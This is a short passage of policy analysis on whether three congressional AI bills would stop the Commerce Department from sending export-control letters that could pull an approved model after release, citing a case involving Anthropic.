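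The effect of any of these bills on developers may depend on whether the Commerce Department can still send export-control letters. Hashim and colleagues describe no clause in the three bills that would stop the department from sending another. If Congress left that power alone, a developer could meet every condition for release and still lose its model three days later, as Anthropic did. To prevent this, a statute would have to protect approved models from such letters, at least until officials could show new evidence of danger.
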